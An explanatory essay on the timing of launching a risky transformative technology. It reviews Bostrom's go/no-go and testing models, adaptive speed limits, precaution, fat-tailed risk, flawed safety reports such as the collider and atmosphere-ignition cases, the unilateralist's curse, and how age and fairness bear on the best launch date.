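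A pass is strong evidence that a system is not terrible. A system with a 99 per cent risk passes only once in a hundred tests, while one with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 times. But a pass does little to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, because systems with those risks pass 90 and 80 per cent of the time. If the two were equally likely before the test, one pass raises the probability of the safer one only to 53 per cent, and five passes in a row raise it to 64 per cent. A failure would be more informative, but failures are rare at those risks.

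More testing would help, but in this model each new test requires more safety progress. Cutting the risk from 50 to 14 per cent, as in the earlier example, allows only five tests. For eight billion people, the difference between a 10 and a 20 per cent risk is 800 million expected deaths.

When test results can change the decision, the best launch date depends on those results, so Bostrom calculates a policy, a rule for whether to launch or wait given each combination of date and test results. He works backwards from the last possible date in steps of about 18 days. Under the best policy, systems that keep passing are launched early and systems that keep failing are held back, whereas a fixed date would be the same for both. Testing improves the expected outcome in all his scenarios, though the gains look small, which he attributes partly to his tests being few and insensitive.

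The model also overstates the value of testing by treating each result as independent evidence about the true risk. Real tests designed by the same people are likely to miss the same flaws, so if the first test misses a flaw, the next four probably will too. Five passes would then be little better evidence of safety than one. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

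### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

People can learn about a technology by studying it before its release or by using it. Economists call these *learning by waiting* and *learning by doing*, and they can support opposite decisions about when to launch. If knowledge comes with time, a society can wait for it without exposing anyone to the technology, but if it comes only from use, a society that waits never learns whether the technology is safe.

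The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study learning by waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Gan summarises their result as favouring gradual adoption when society learns about the risks over time. The reasoning is close to that of the island study. If people can't withdraw a technology, each extra use reduces their chance of avoiding harm, so they should limit its use until they know more. Joshua Gans (2025) studies learning from adoption itself and finds that it generally favours faster adoption.

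Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in one model in *Technology Speed Limits*. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The further the technology spreads, the more society gains if it is good or loses if it is bad. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble than society, either because it collects more of the gains or because it suffers less of the harm.

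The regulator could tax the firm, cap the technology's final size, or combine many such rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the firm may have scaled up by each date and is adjusted as public evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might let a firm serve 1 per cent of the population in the first year, then raise the cap to 10 per cent if no harm appears or keep it at 1 per cent if harm does appear.

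They prove two theorems about a speed limit set at the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself:

- No other rule guarantees society a better result in the worst case, however the firm learns and however keen it is to gamble (within the assumptions above).
- If the technology can have only a limited number of sizes, this is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace, whatever had happened in the meantime.

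The first theorem holds because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. If the firm goes slower than the limit, it probably has bad news or is waiting to see whether any arrives, and a more cautious society would also want the delay. If it goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets what the regulator would have chosen anyway. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm knows.

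Both results still hold when Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to cover safety work. In the extended model, a bad technology can turn good over time, but the more widely it has spread, the more slowly this happens.

The theorems establish what form a rule should take, but not how fast is too fast. To set the limit, the regulator has to work out what it would do if it were in charge, which requires the same uncertain estimates of risk and benefit as the earlier models. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them.

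The model has only one firm, so it leaves out the risk that slowing a firm down hands the lead to a rival. It also doesn't cover a firm that is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits. A speed limit would not make such a firm move faster. Finally, the rule with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the best rule on average.

### Harm that comes all at once

Gradual release works when the first users can reveal a danger without exposing everyone else to it. Suppose a vaccine for a million people has an 80 per cent chance of adding ten years to each recipient's life and a 20 per cent chance of taking away 30. Vaccinating everyone at once would add an expected 2 million years of life. If officials vaccinate 10,000 people first and give it to the other 990,000 only if that goes well, the expected gain rises to 7.94 million years, ignoring the delay, because a harmful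 vaccine would reach only the first 10,000.

Now suppose the vaccine is live and the bad version spreads from person to person. The first injections then carry the full 20 per cent chance of harm to the whole million. The expected gain from starting small drops back to 2 million years, the same as vaccinating everyone at once, and the delay makes it slightly worse. No release schedule can help, so officials would have to learn about the vaccine from animal or laboratory tests before anyone received it.

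Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that harm grows smoothly from zero as the technology spreads, so a very small release can do only very little damage. This assumption excludes a technology that could destroy everything from a single site.

A hidden threshold causes a different problem. Suppose a firm scales up a technology in ten steps, and there is a 30 per cent chance that one of them kills everyone without warning. Each step is equally likely to be the fatal one. After nine safe steps, the risk of the last is only about 4 per cent, but people had to run a 27 per cent risk of extinction to find that out. If the danger could appear only at full scale, people would learn nothing about it from nine safe steps, and the risk of the last would still be 30 per cent. Small steps lower the total risk only if something goes wrong early in a way that people survive and recognise.

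The steps also have to be far enough apart for harm to show. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention side effects that become visible only after enough time, however many people use the technology. If a harm takes ten years to appear and the number of users doubles every year, the technology will have about a thousand times as many users when the first ones fall ill as it had at launch.

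## Deciding when nobody knows the probabilities

All the models so far take the launch risk and the benefit as given. For a technology nobody has launched before, those numbers come from expert judgement, and experts can disagree enormously, as Clancy's two groups of forecasters did about the probability of extinction.

Engineers have faced a milder version of this problem. In 1986, some warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, although they had no large statistical trials to support their warning. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares them to people who warn about AI. It argues that contested estimates are normal in risk management, and that people have to use them whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

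### When the disagreement matters

People can sometimes agree on a choice without agreeing on the probabilities. On the island, treating everyone today is better than never treating anyone as long as the risk is below two thirds. If the chemists' estimates range from 10 to 60 per cent, they can all agree that treating everyone today is the better of the two, but they can't if the estimates go up to 90 per cent.

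A simple way to combine estimates is to average them. Suppose half the experts say that the launch risk is 1 per cent and half say 50 per cent. The ordinary average is 25.5 per cent. In the main timing example, people should launch once the risk falls to about 19 per cent, so they should wait. But some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which here is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. That is about 7 per cent, so people should launch at once. If each group is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is correct for this model, because expected years of life fall in a straight line as the risk rises.

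Averaging doesn't work for the speed of safety progress. Suppose it is equally likely that each year of work removes 1 per cent or 19 per cent of the remaining risk. The average is 10 per cent, and at that rate a risk of 50 per cent would fall to 6 per cent in 20 years. But the expected risk would be 21 per cent, because the slow case would leave most of the danger in place.

All this assumes that somebody can say how likely each group of experts is to be right. The precautionary principle is meant for cases where those probabilities are unknown.

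### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has many versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed only that they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions would stop an activity until people fully understand its possible harms, and few new technologies could pass that test.

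In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which strong precaution is reasonable. He started from *maximin*, a rule that compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, maximin is absurd, since nobody who followed it would cross a road. Gardiner borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls a set of conditions under which it makes sense:

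1. The decision makers have no probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have.
2. The cautious option guarantees them some minimum, and they care little about gains above it.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.

If all three conditions hold, they should take the cautious option. Gardiner also requires the bad outcomes to be realistic, because otherwise anyone could block any proposal by imagining a disaster.

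A hypothetical live vaccine against the common cold might mutate into something deadly, and nobody can estimate the chance. People who go without it will sneeze for a few days, while the worst outcome of using it is mass death. All three premises hold, and it is hard to disagree with the conclusion that the vaccine should not be used.

The argument is much weaker when people are also dying under the status quo. The first premise then does not fully hold, because although the probability that a launch goes wrong may be unreliable, the death rate without one is well measured. Maximin ignores the reliable figure as well as the unreliable one. It would also rule out a launch after safety work had cut the best estimate of the risk from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, as long as the catastrophe was still realistic.

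The second premise is false on the island, because a successful treatment there would triple the years people have left. A healthy young person in a rich country might care little about living past 90, but a patient with six months left will care a great deal about living longer. So the premise can be true for only some of the people affected by a single launch decision.

Extinction satisfies the third premise, but the cautious option must also have no outcome as bad. For each person now alive, the worst outcome of either launching or waiting is to die tomorrow, so maximin applied person by person is a tie. Applied to humanity as a whole, it favours waiting, because ordinary deaths don't end the human race. But if a war or an engineered plague could end it during the wait, the two options have the same worst outcome and maximin favours neither.

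Extinction through waiting may be less realistic than extinction through launching, but that is a judgement about probability, and under the first premise nobody can make such judgements. Gardiner's argument therefore holds only if people know roughly which disasters are credible but not much more than that.

Others doubt that a single principle can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle does, and that these practices can't be ranked from weaker to stronger.

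### Can precaution forbid both options?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, a drug regulator who had to avoid any option that might cause grave harm could neither approve a new drug nor delay it. Sunstein thinks people miss this problem because they notice only some of the dangers, usually those of whatever is new.

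One of the defenders' replies is to restrict the principle, as Gardiner does, to cases that meet his premises. This avoids the paradox, but the principle then rarely applies when both launching and waiting lead to deaths.

Another argument is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, the people who launch the technology would be responsible for a catastrophe in a way that nobody is responsible for deaths from old age. Many people believe something like this. The argument is less convincing for a government or a health service, whose job includes protecting people from disease.

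A more promising reply is to define "catastrophe" in advance and apply the same definition to each option. If a catastrophe means human extinction, the principle forbids launching but allows waiting, at least while nothing else threatens extinction. If it means tens of millions of deaths, the principle forbids both, since that many people die of ordinary causes every year. The definition therefore determines what the principle forbids, and people will disagree about the definition for the same reasons they disagree about the launch.

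Some defenders of the precautionary principle read it as a standard of proof rather than a rule for choosing between options. Under this reading, nobody may call a new technology safe without strong evidence. This version is easy to accept, but it gives no guidance on what to do if strong evidence never comes.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) examines Martin Peterson's harsher criticism, made in 2006, that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and so can't work as a decision rule. Such a conflict could arise if avoiding catastrophe always comes first, because reducing its probability by one in a trillion would then justify letting any number of people die of curable diseases.

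### Fat tails

Precautionary rules require giving special weight to the worst outcomes. Using climate change as his example, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary expected-value reasoning can give them similar weight when people are uncertain enough.

The *tail* of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, the probability falls exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme, and in a fat tail it falls more slowly. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed curve for the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. He set both to give a 50 per cent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C.

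| Warming of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

The curves look similar over the range that scientists know something about. At 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) gives a reason to expect fat tails. Suppose outcomes follow a thin-tailed bell curve, but nobody knows how wide it is. A sensible person averages over all the possible widths. The very wide curves may be unlikely, but they account for nearly all the extreme outcomes, so the average has a fat tail. More data would help, but extreme events are rare by definition, and no finite amount of data makes the tail thin.

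The worst catastrophes can dominate the expected loss even when they are the least likely. Suppose catastrophes come in grades, each half as likely as the grade before but three times as bad. Each grade then adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total has no limit. If each grade were only a tenth as likely as the one before, it would add three-tenths as much as the last, and the total would be finite.

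In Weitzman's model, the harm of losing income grows without limit as income approaches zero, and with a fat tail, the probability of such losses falls too slowly to keep the expected harm finite. People should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount now for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem", but he didn't take the infinity literally. He proposed capping the loss at something like the value of civilisation as a whole. The answer then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows.

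### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that Weitzman's result requires both a fat enough tail and harm that becomes infinite as consumption falls to zero. He finds the second assumption unrealistic. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth. On Weitzman's assumption, people should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, but real societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it costs too much.

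He also objects that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing anyone does can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, those strikes don't affect what people should do, however bad they are. A planner can test whether extreme events change the best policy. For earthquakes, the planner could calculate how far from a fault to build, first counting only earthquakes likely enough to happen once a century, then adding rarer ones. If the best distance stops changing much as rarer earthquakes are added, the tail is manageable. Under the dismal theorem, the distance would keep growing.

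Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the criticisms of the theorem and found the one about policy weaker than it looks. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely but doesn't rule it out. When Millner included this, the theorem could apply to the choice of policy too, even with only moderate risk aversion. He agreed with the criticism of the utility function. Changing the function removes the infinity, but someone then has to decide how bad a catastrophe is. That is an ethical judgment, and the original formula had implied one without anyone choosing it.

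Bostrom's go/no-go model mostly avoids this problem. It measures outcomes in years of life, so the worst outcome is zero more years, and every catastrophe that kills everyone counts the same. Unless risk aversion over remaining years is 1 or more, a fat tail could produce an infinite loss only if some outcomes were much worse than death or the model counted an enormous number of future people.

### Does an uncertain upside cancel the effect?

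If nobody knows how bad a new technology could be, nobody knows how good it could be either. Whether the extreme harms and benefits cancel out depends on how people value them.

Suppose the value of consumption c is −1/c, a standard curve with a risk aversion of 2. Someone who starts with one unit of consumption has a value of −1. Infinite consumption would raise that to 0, a gain of 1, and losing half would lower it to −2, a loss of 1. An even chance of either is therefore no better than keeping the one unit. Losing nine tenths would lower the value to −10, a loss of 9. Because the gain can never exceed 1 but the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, no upside, however fat its tail, can balance an unlimited loss.

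In Bostrom's models, by contrast, the possible loss is limited because remaining years of life can't fall below zero, while longer lives can add value without limit. If people value every year equally, and the chance of living beyond a given age halves each time that age doubles, the expected gain is infinite and any launch risk below 100 per cent passes the go/no-go test. That conclusion is no more believable than the idea that we should pay $10 trillion to stop an impossible asteroid.

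If value has both a ceiling and a floor, unlikely extremes, good or bad, cannot completely determine the decision. Such extremes also have less influence on the timing rule, under which people should wait when the risk is above a certain level, even if the prize is infinite. An unmeasured benefit can be a good reason to launch eventually, but it is a poor reason to ignore an unmeasured danger.

### When the calculation is wrong

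Experts sometimes claim that a catastrophe is almost impossible. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) asks what to believe if a careful report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure applies only if the report's argument is sound, and the chance that the report contains a serious mistake is probably much higher than one in a billion.

Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

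P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the second half of the formula is one in a million. The real risk is then about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A one in a thousand chance that the report is wrong is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake can be in the background theory, the model of the particular case or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet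 knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

This correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny. It might raise a reported risk of 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent, a negligible change. When the reported risk is close to 100 per cent, the correction lowers the estimate.

Suppose developers calculate a launch risk of 1 in 10,000. If there is a 5 per cent chance that their argument is flawed, and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is about 1 per cent. Refining the same argument until it gives 1 in a million would leave the overall risk at about 1 per cent. To reduce it, the developers would need separate arguments that don't share weak points.

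Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but they say that not dropping it is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. Philosophers discuss a related worry called "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gets their way by threatening a disaster so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster, right or wrong, are far from minute.

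### The collider safety reports

Physicists had to answer such questions before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into similar matter. The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have caused violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we observe.

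Two groups of physicists used such evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) converted those limits into expected deaths. One group's main limit, 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, allows up to 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. The other group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. The real risk could be far lower than these limits, or zero.

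Kent also found that the physicists had misread their own figures. The first group wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But their limit allowed up to a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth in each ten-year run, and 500 million years is 50 million such runs, so the limit was compatible with the Earth being destroyed in that time. The second group withdrew similar reassurances after Kent objected.

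The argument also had a gap, because Earth's survival proves less than it seems to. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on a planet that had been lucky would be left to study the question. Bostrom and the cosmologist Max Tegmark corrected for this in 2005 and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues note that the collider had been running for five years by then.

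For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the worry was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed:

- Several theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate at once.
- If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made black holes that got stuck in the Earth or other bodies, and those bodies have survived.
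- If it were stable and uncharged, it would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Relying on several arguments is much safer than relying on one. If three independent arguments each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a million. But the actual arguments rely on some of the same physics, so they aren't fully independent.

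Giddings and Mangano didn't publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, then by the formula the chance of disaster given a flawed argument must be below about 0.15 per cent. That limit is almost the same whether the report's own figure is 10⁻⁴⁰ or one in a billion.

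They thought it overconfident to assume less than 0.15 per cent without an argument, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't settle the question. This may be too harsh. Even if the report contained a mistake, a disaster would still require several speculative ideas to be true at once, so a physicist could reasonably choose a figure well below 0.15 per cent. But that figure would be a judgement about the unknown, and the estimate of the collider's safety would depend on it far more than on anything in the calculation.

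### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

An earlier generation of physicists faced the same problem in wartime. Early in the American atomic bomb project, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, which would release more heat and spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took his calculations to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. They concluded that it wouldn't happen, and the army tested the first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945. The flash lasted so long that James Conant, one of the scientists watching, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

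The best-known written calculation is from August 1946, a year after the test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they lacked data, they assumed the more dangerous case. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains.

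The factor of 1.6 was the margin left after several pessimistic assumptions, at a temperature no bomb of the time could produce in a large enough volume of air, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and that even then another form of energy loss would stop the reaction. The three physicists nevertheless admitted that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

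They gave no probability. The famous figure comes from the writer Pearl Buck, who reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have refused to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

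Later work supported Bethe. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that no bomb could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do, it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite them.

Los Alamos, the laboratory behind the 1946 report, was less successful at predicting the yield of Castle Bravo, a bomb tested in 1954. Ord and colleagues recount that its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons. The physicists understood the theory and knew the stakes, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the yield was 15 megatons. The fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

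### One optimist is enough

If several people can each launch the technology, their errors in judging its risk don't average out. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group of people will act too often if each relies on their own judgement, even if they all want what is best for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar case of an auction, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize's value the most.

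Suppose launching would be bad by one unit of value. Each person's estimate is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of one unit, so about two thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. Each person launches if their own estimate is above zero. One person acting alone will launch 16 per cent of the time. With five people, the chance that nobody launches is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 per cent, so at least one of them launches 58 per cent of the time. With ten people, that rises to 82 per cent.

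None of them needs to be reckless, selfish or racing the others. More disagreement makes the problem worse. If the typical error is two units instead of one, a single person launches 31 per cent of the time, and at least one of five launches 84 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent. If all five relied on the same mistaken report, the chance of a launch would fall to that of a single person.

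Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people should give some weight to what the others would decide instead of acting on their own estimates. The five could vote, or each could set a stricter standard. If each launched only when their estimate was above about 0.8 units, the group would launch by mistake 16 per cent of the time, as often as one person deciding alone.

But the rule also has to allow good launches. The table compares several rules for five people, both when launching would make things one unit worse and when it would make them one unit better.

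| Who can launch | Launches when it is bad | Launches when it is good |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | over 99.9% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| Only all five together | 0.01% | 42% |

If each person has a veto, the curse is reversed, because the most pessimistic of the five decides. The group then rejects a good launch 58 per cent of the time, which is also a serious failure if the technology could save millions of lives. A majority vote does well here, but only because the benefit of a good launch equals the harm of a bad one. If the bad outcome were extinction, the group would have reason to require more than a majority.

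A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that the historical record doesn't support the principle of conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection is fair for most inventions, whose failures people can survive and correct, but much weaker for a launch that could kill everyone, because no historical record could include a launch that had done so.

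## Whose gains and losses count

The five people in that calculation want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. Real people also differ in how much they would gain from a launch and how long they can wait for it.

### The old and the young

Bostrom runs his models for the world's population as a whole, but he grants that no single launch date is best for everyone. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and safe.

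To see how far apart they could be, suppose an adult's yearly chance of dying doubles every eight years and reaches 5.6 per cent at 80, which is roughly the pattern in rich countries. The other assumptions are those of the main timing example, with a launch risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Applying the stopping rule to one person at a time gives these dates:

| Age today | Best wait | Risk at launch |
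|---|---|---|
| 80 | just over 2 years | 39% |
| 60 | 10 years | 18% |
| 40 | 19 years | 7% |
| 20 | 28 years | 3% |

A launch in 28 years would suit today's 20-year-olds, but only about one in 800 of today's 80-year-olds would live to see it. The 80-year-olds would do better with a launch in two years, which would cut a 20-year-old's chance of getting the long life from 94 per cent to 61 per cent. Illness can matter more than age. A patient with a life expectancy of two years should want the launch today, even if the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent.

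A person's present quality of life also matters, mainly if they discount the future. With a 3 per cent discount rate and an average of 40 years left to live, someone whose life would be no better after a launch should wait 11.3 years, while someone whose life would be five times better should wait 4.7 years.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries would have more to gain from an early launch, provided that the new medicine reached them, because they have fewer years left on average. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average years remaining is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but it doesn't close. He sets aside the possibility that the country that launches first would keep more of the benefits. If poor countries got the treatments 20 years late, their people would run the same risk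 at launch as everyone else for a smaller and later benefit.

These claims are about people's interests, which may differ from their opinions. An 80-year-old may want to wait for the sake of a grandchild, while the grandchild may want to hurry for the sake of the grandparent. Bostrom guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Who is worse off?

A *prioritarian* gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. This is separate from diminishing returns. A poor person may benefit more from a hundred dollars than a rich person would, but a prioritarian would favour the poor person even if both benefited equally.

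Bostrom argues that prioritarian weighting makes the best launch date earlier, because badly off people have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble, and the sick and the old among them are less able to wait for better odds. How much it changes the date, and in which direction, depends on who counts as badly off. In a society of one 80-year-old and one 20-year-old, with the death rates above, the best wait is about six years if their interests count equally, four and a half if the older person's count double, and ten if the younger person's do.

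Bostrom considers four ways in which length of life could affect how badly off someone is:

| A person is badly off if they have | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| few years left | the old and the sick | earlier |
| lived few years so far | the young | later |
| a short life in total | people who will die early, whatever their age now | disputed |
| not yet reached about 70 | the young | much later |

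He rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease and will both die at 30, but there is one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived less time so far. The third measure treats them equally, which seems right.

The third measure is harder to apply to a whole population. Bostrom estimates that if life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising at its recent rate, people now around 80 will have the shortest total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. The measure would then favour an early launch. If medical progress stopped, the order would reverse, because a 20-year-old could still die before 80 and would therefore have a shorter expected lifespan than an 80-year-old. The third measure therefore supports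 hurrying only if ordinary medicine keeps improving, which would also reduce the harm of waiting.

### A complete life at seventy

Bostrom calls the fourth measure the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad for a person, but living far past that age makes them little better off because they have already had a full life.

On this view, a launch would bring much less benefit. Suppose the 20-year-old in the first table cares only about reaching 70. At ordinary death rates, her chance of doing so is about 76 per cent, so she should refuse an immediate launch if its risk is above 21 per cent. If she valued every year equally, she could accept a risk of up to 96 per cent.

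Her best date hardly changes, because she wanted to wait 28 years anyway. But a 60-year-old who cares only about reaching 70 should want no launch for the next ten years. People over 70, who would otherwise want a launch within about six years, now have little to gain or lose from it (unless it would also make their remaining years better). With the most impatient people out of the calculation, the best date for the whole population is much later.

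Bostrom thinks people hold this view because they confuse old age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, loneliness and declining abilities. Extra years in that condition may be worth little, but it doesn't follow that extra years in restored health, with friends and family still alive, would be too. He also notes that hospital patients aged 80 and over were reluctant to give up time alive for better health. People speaking on their behalf underestimated this reluctance, and patients who were still alive a year later were then willing to give up even less time.

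That is a good answer to anyone who thinks later years have little value, but a weaker one to what medical ethicists call the *fair innings* argument, for which Bostrom cites the philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams. Defenders of that argument can agree that a healthy 90-year-old has every reason to want another decade. They say that someone who dies at 25 has missed a share of life that most people get, so in fairness a 25-year-old should have priority over a 75-year-old when doctors can't help both. Similarly, it could be unfair to risk young people's first 70 years to give older people a chance of several hundred more.

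Bostrom notes that if people normally lived to 500, a fair share of life would presumably grow to match. But the young have to run the risk before anyone lives that long. The stronger reply to the fair innings argument is that some of the people who will miss their fair share are children dying now, and they need an early launch as much as any 80-year-old does. The argument favours delay only because far more young people are healthy than dying.

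### Killing 97 per cent for the benefit of the rest

Launch risk can mean the probability that everyone dies or, as Bostrom allows in a footnote, more generally the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills.

A reader of the forum version based an objection on this. Suppose someone offered to kill 97 per cent of humanity, chosen by lot, and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years of life each. The average is 42 years per person. That is more than 40, so the plan passes the go/no-go rule, but almost anyone would call it monstrous. The reader argued that a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is even worse, at least for people who care a little about future generations, because it would probably leave nobody. The lottery would leave about 240 million survivors, roughly the world's population two thousand years ago, who could have children.

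The objection also applies at risks well below 97 per cent. In the main timing example, the best launch date comes when the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. By the same calculation, launching then is equivalent to a lottery that kills 1.5 billion people so that the rest can live much longer.

The lottery and the gamble are the same *ex ante*, when judged by each person's prospects beforehand, because everybody has an equal chance of dying. They are very different *ex post*, when judged by who has lost once it is over. The lottery has winners who owe their long lives to other people's deaths, whereas after the gamble either everyone is alive or everyone is dead.

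Bostrom replies that a lottery gives people equal chances but extremely unequal outcomes, and some egalitarians care about outcomes. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress to continue is not, even if the consequences are the same.

Bostrom's reply weakens the step from "the lottery is monstrous" to "the gamble is monstrous". Much of our horror at the lottery comes from the fact that some people kill others for their own benefit. If every patient freely chose an operation with a 19 per cent death rate because it was their own best chance, few people would call the surgeons murderers, although the same share would die as in the lottery. The next section discusses whether people have to agree to the gamble first. But the reply doesn't answer the other half of the objection. Anyone who gives even a little weight to future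 generations has a reason to think the gamble worse than the lottery, and a model that counts only the years of people now alive leaves out that reason.

### Astronomical waste

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asked how much would be lost through a delay if future people counted fully. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If advanced technology could support ten billion people around each star, the region could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If the people were computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

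Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a minute fraction of what the future could contain, while extinction loses all of it. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1 per cent of them. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom's advice to utilitarians who count possible people is simply to minimise existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential.

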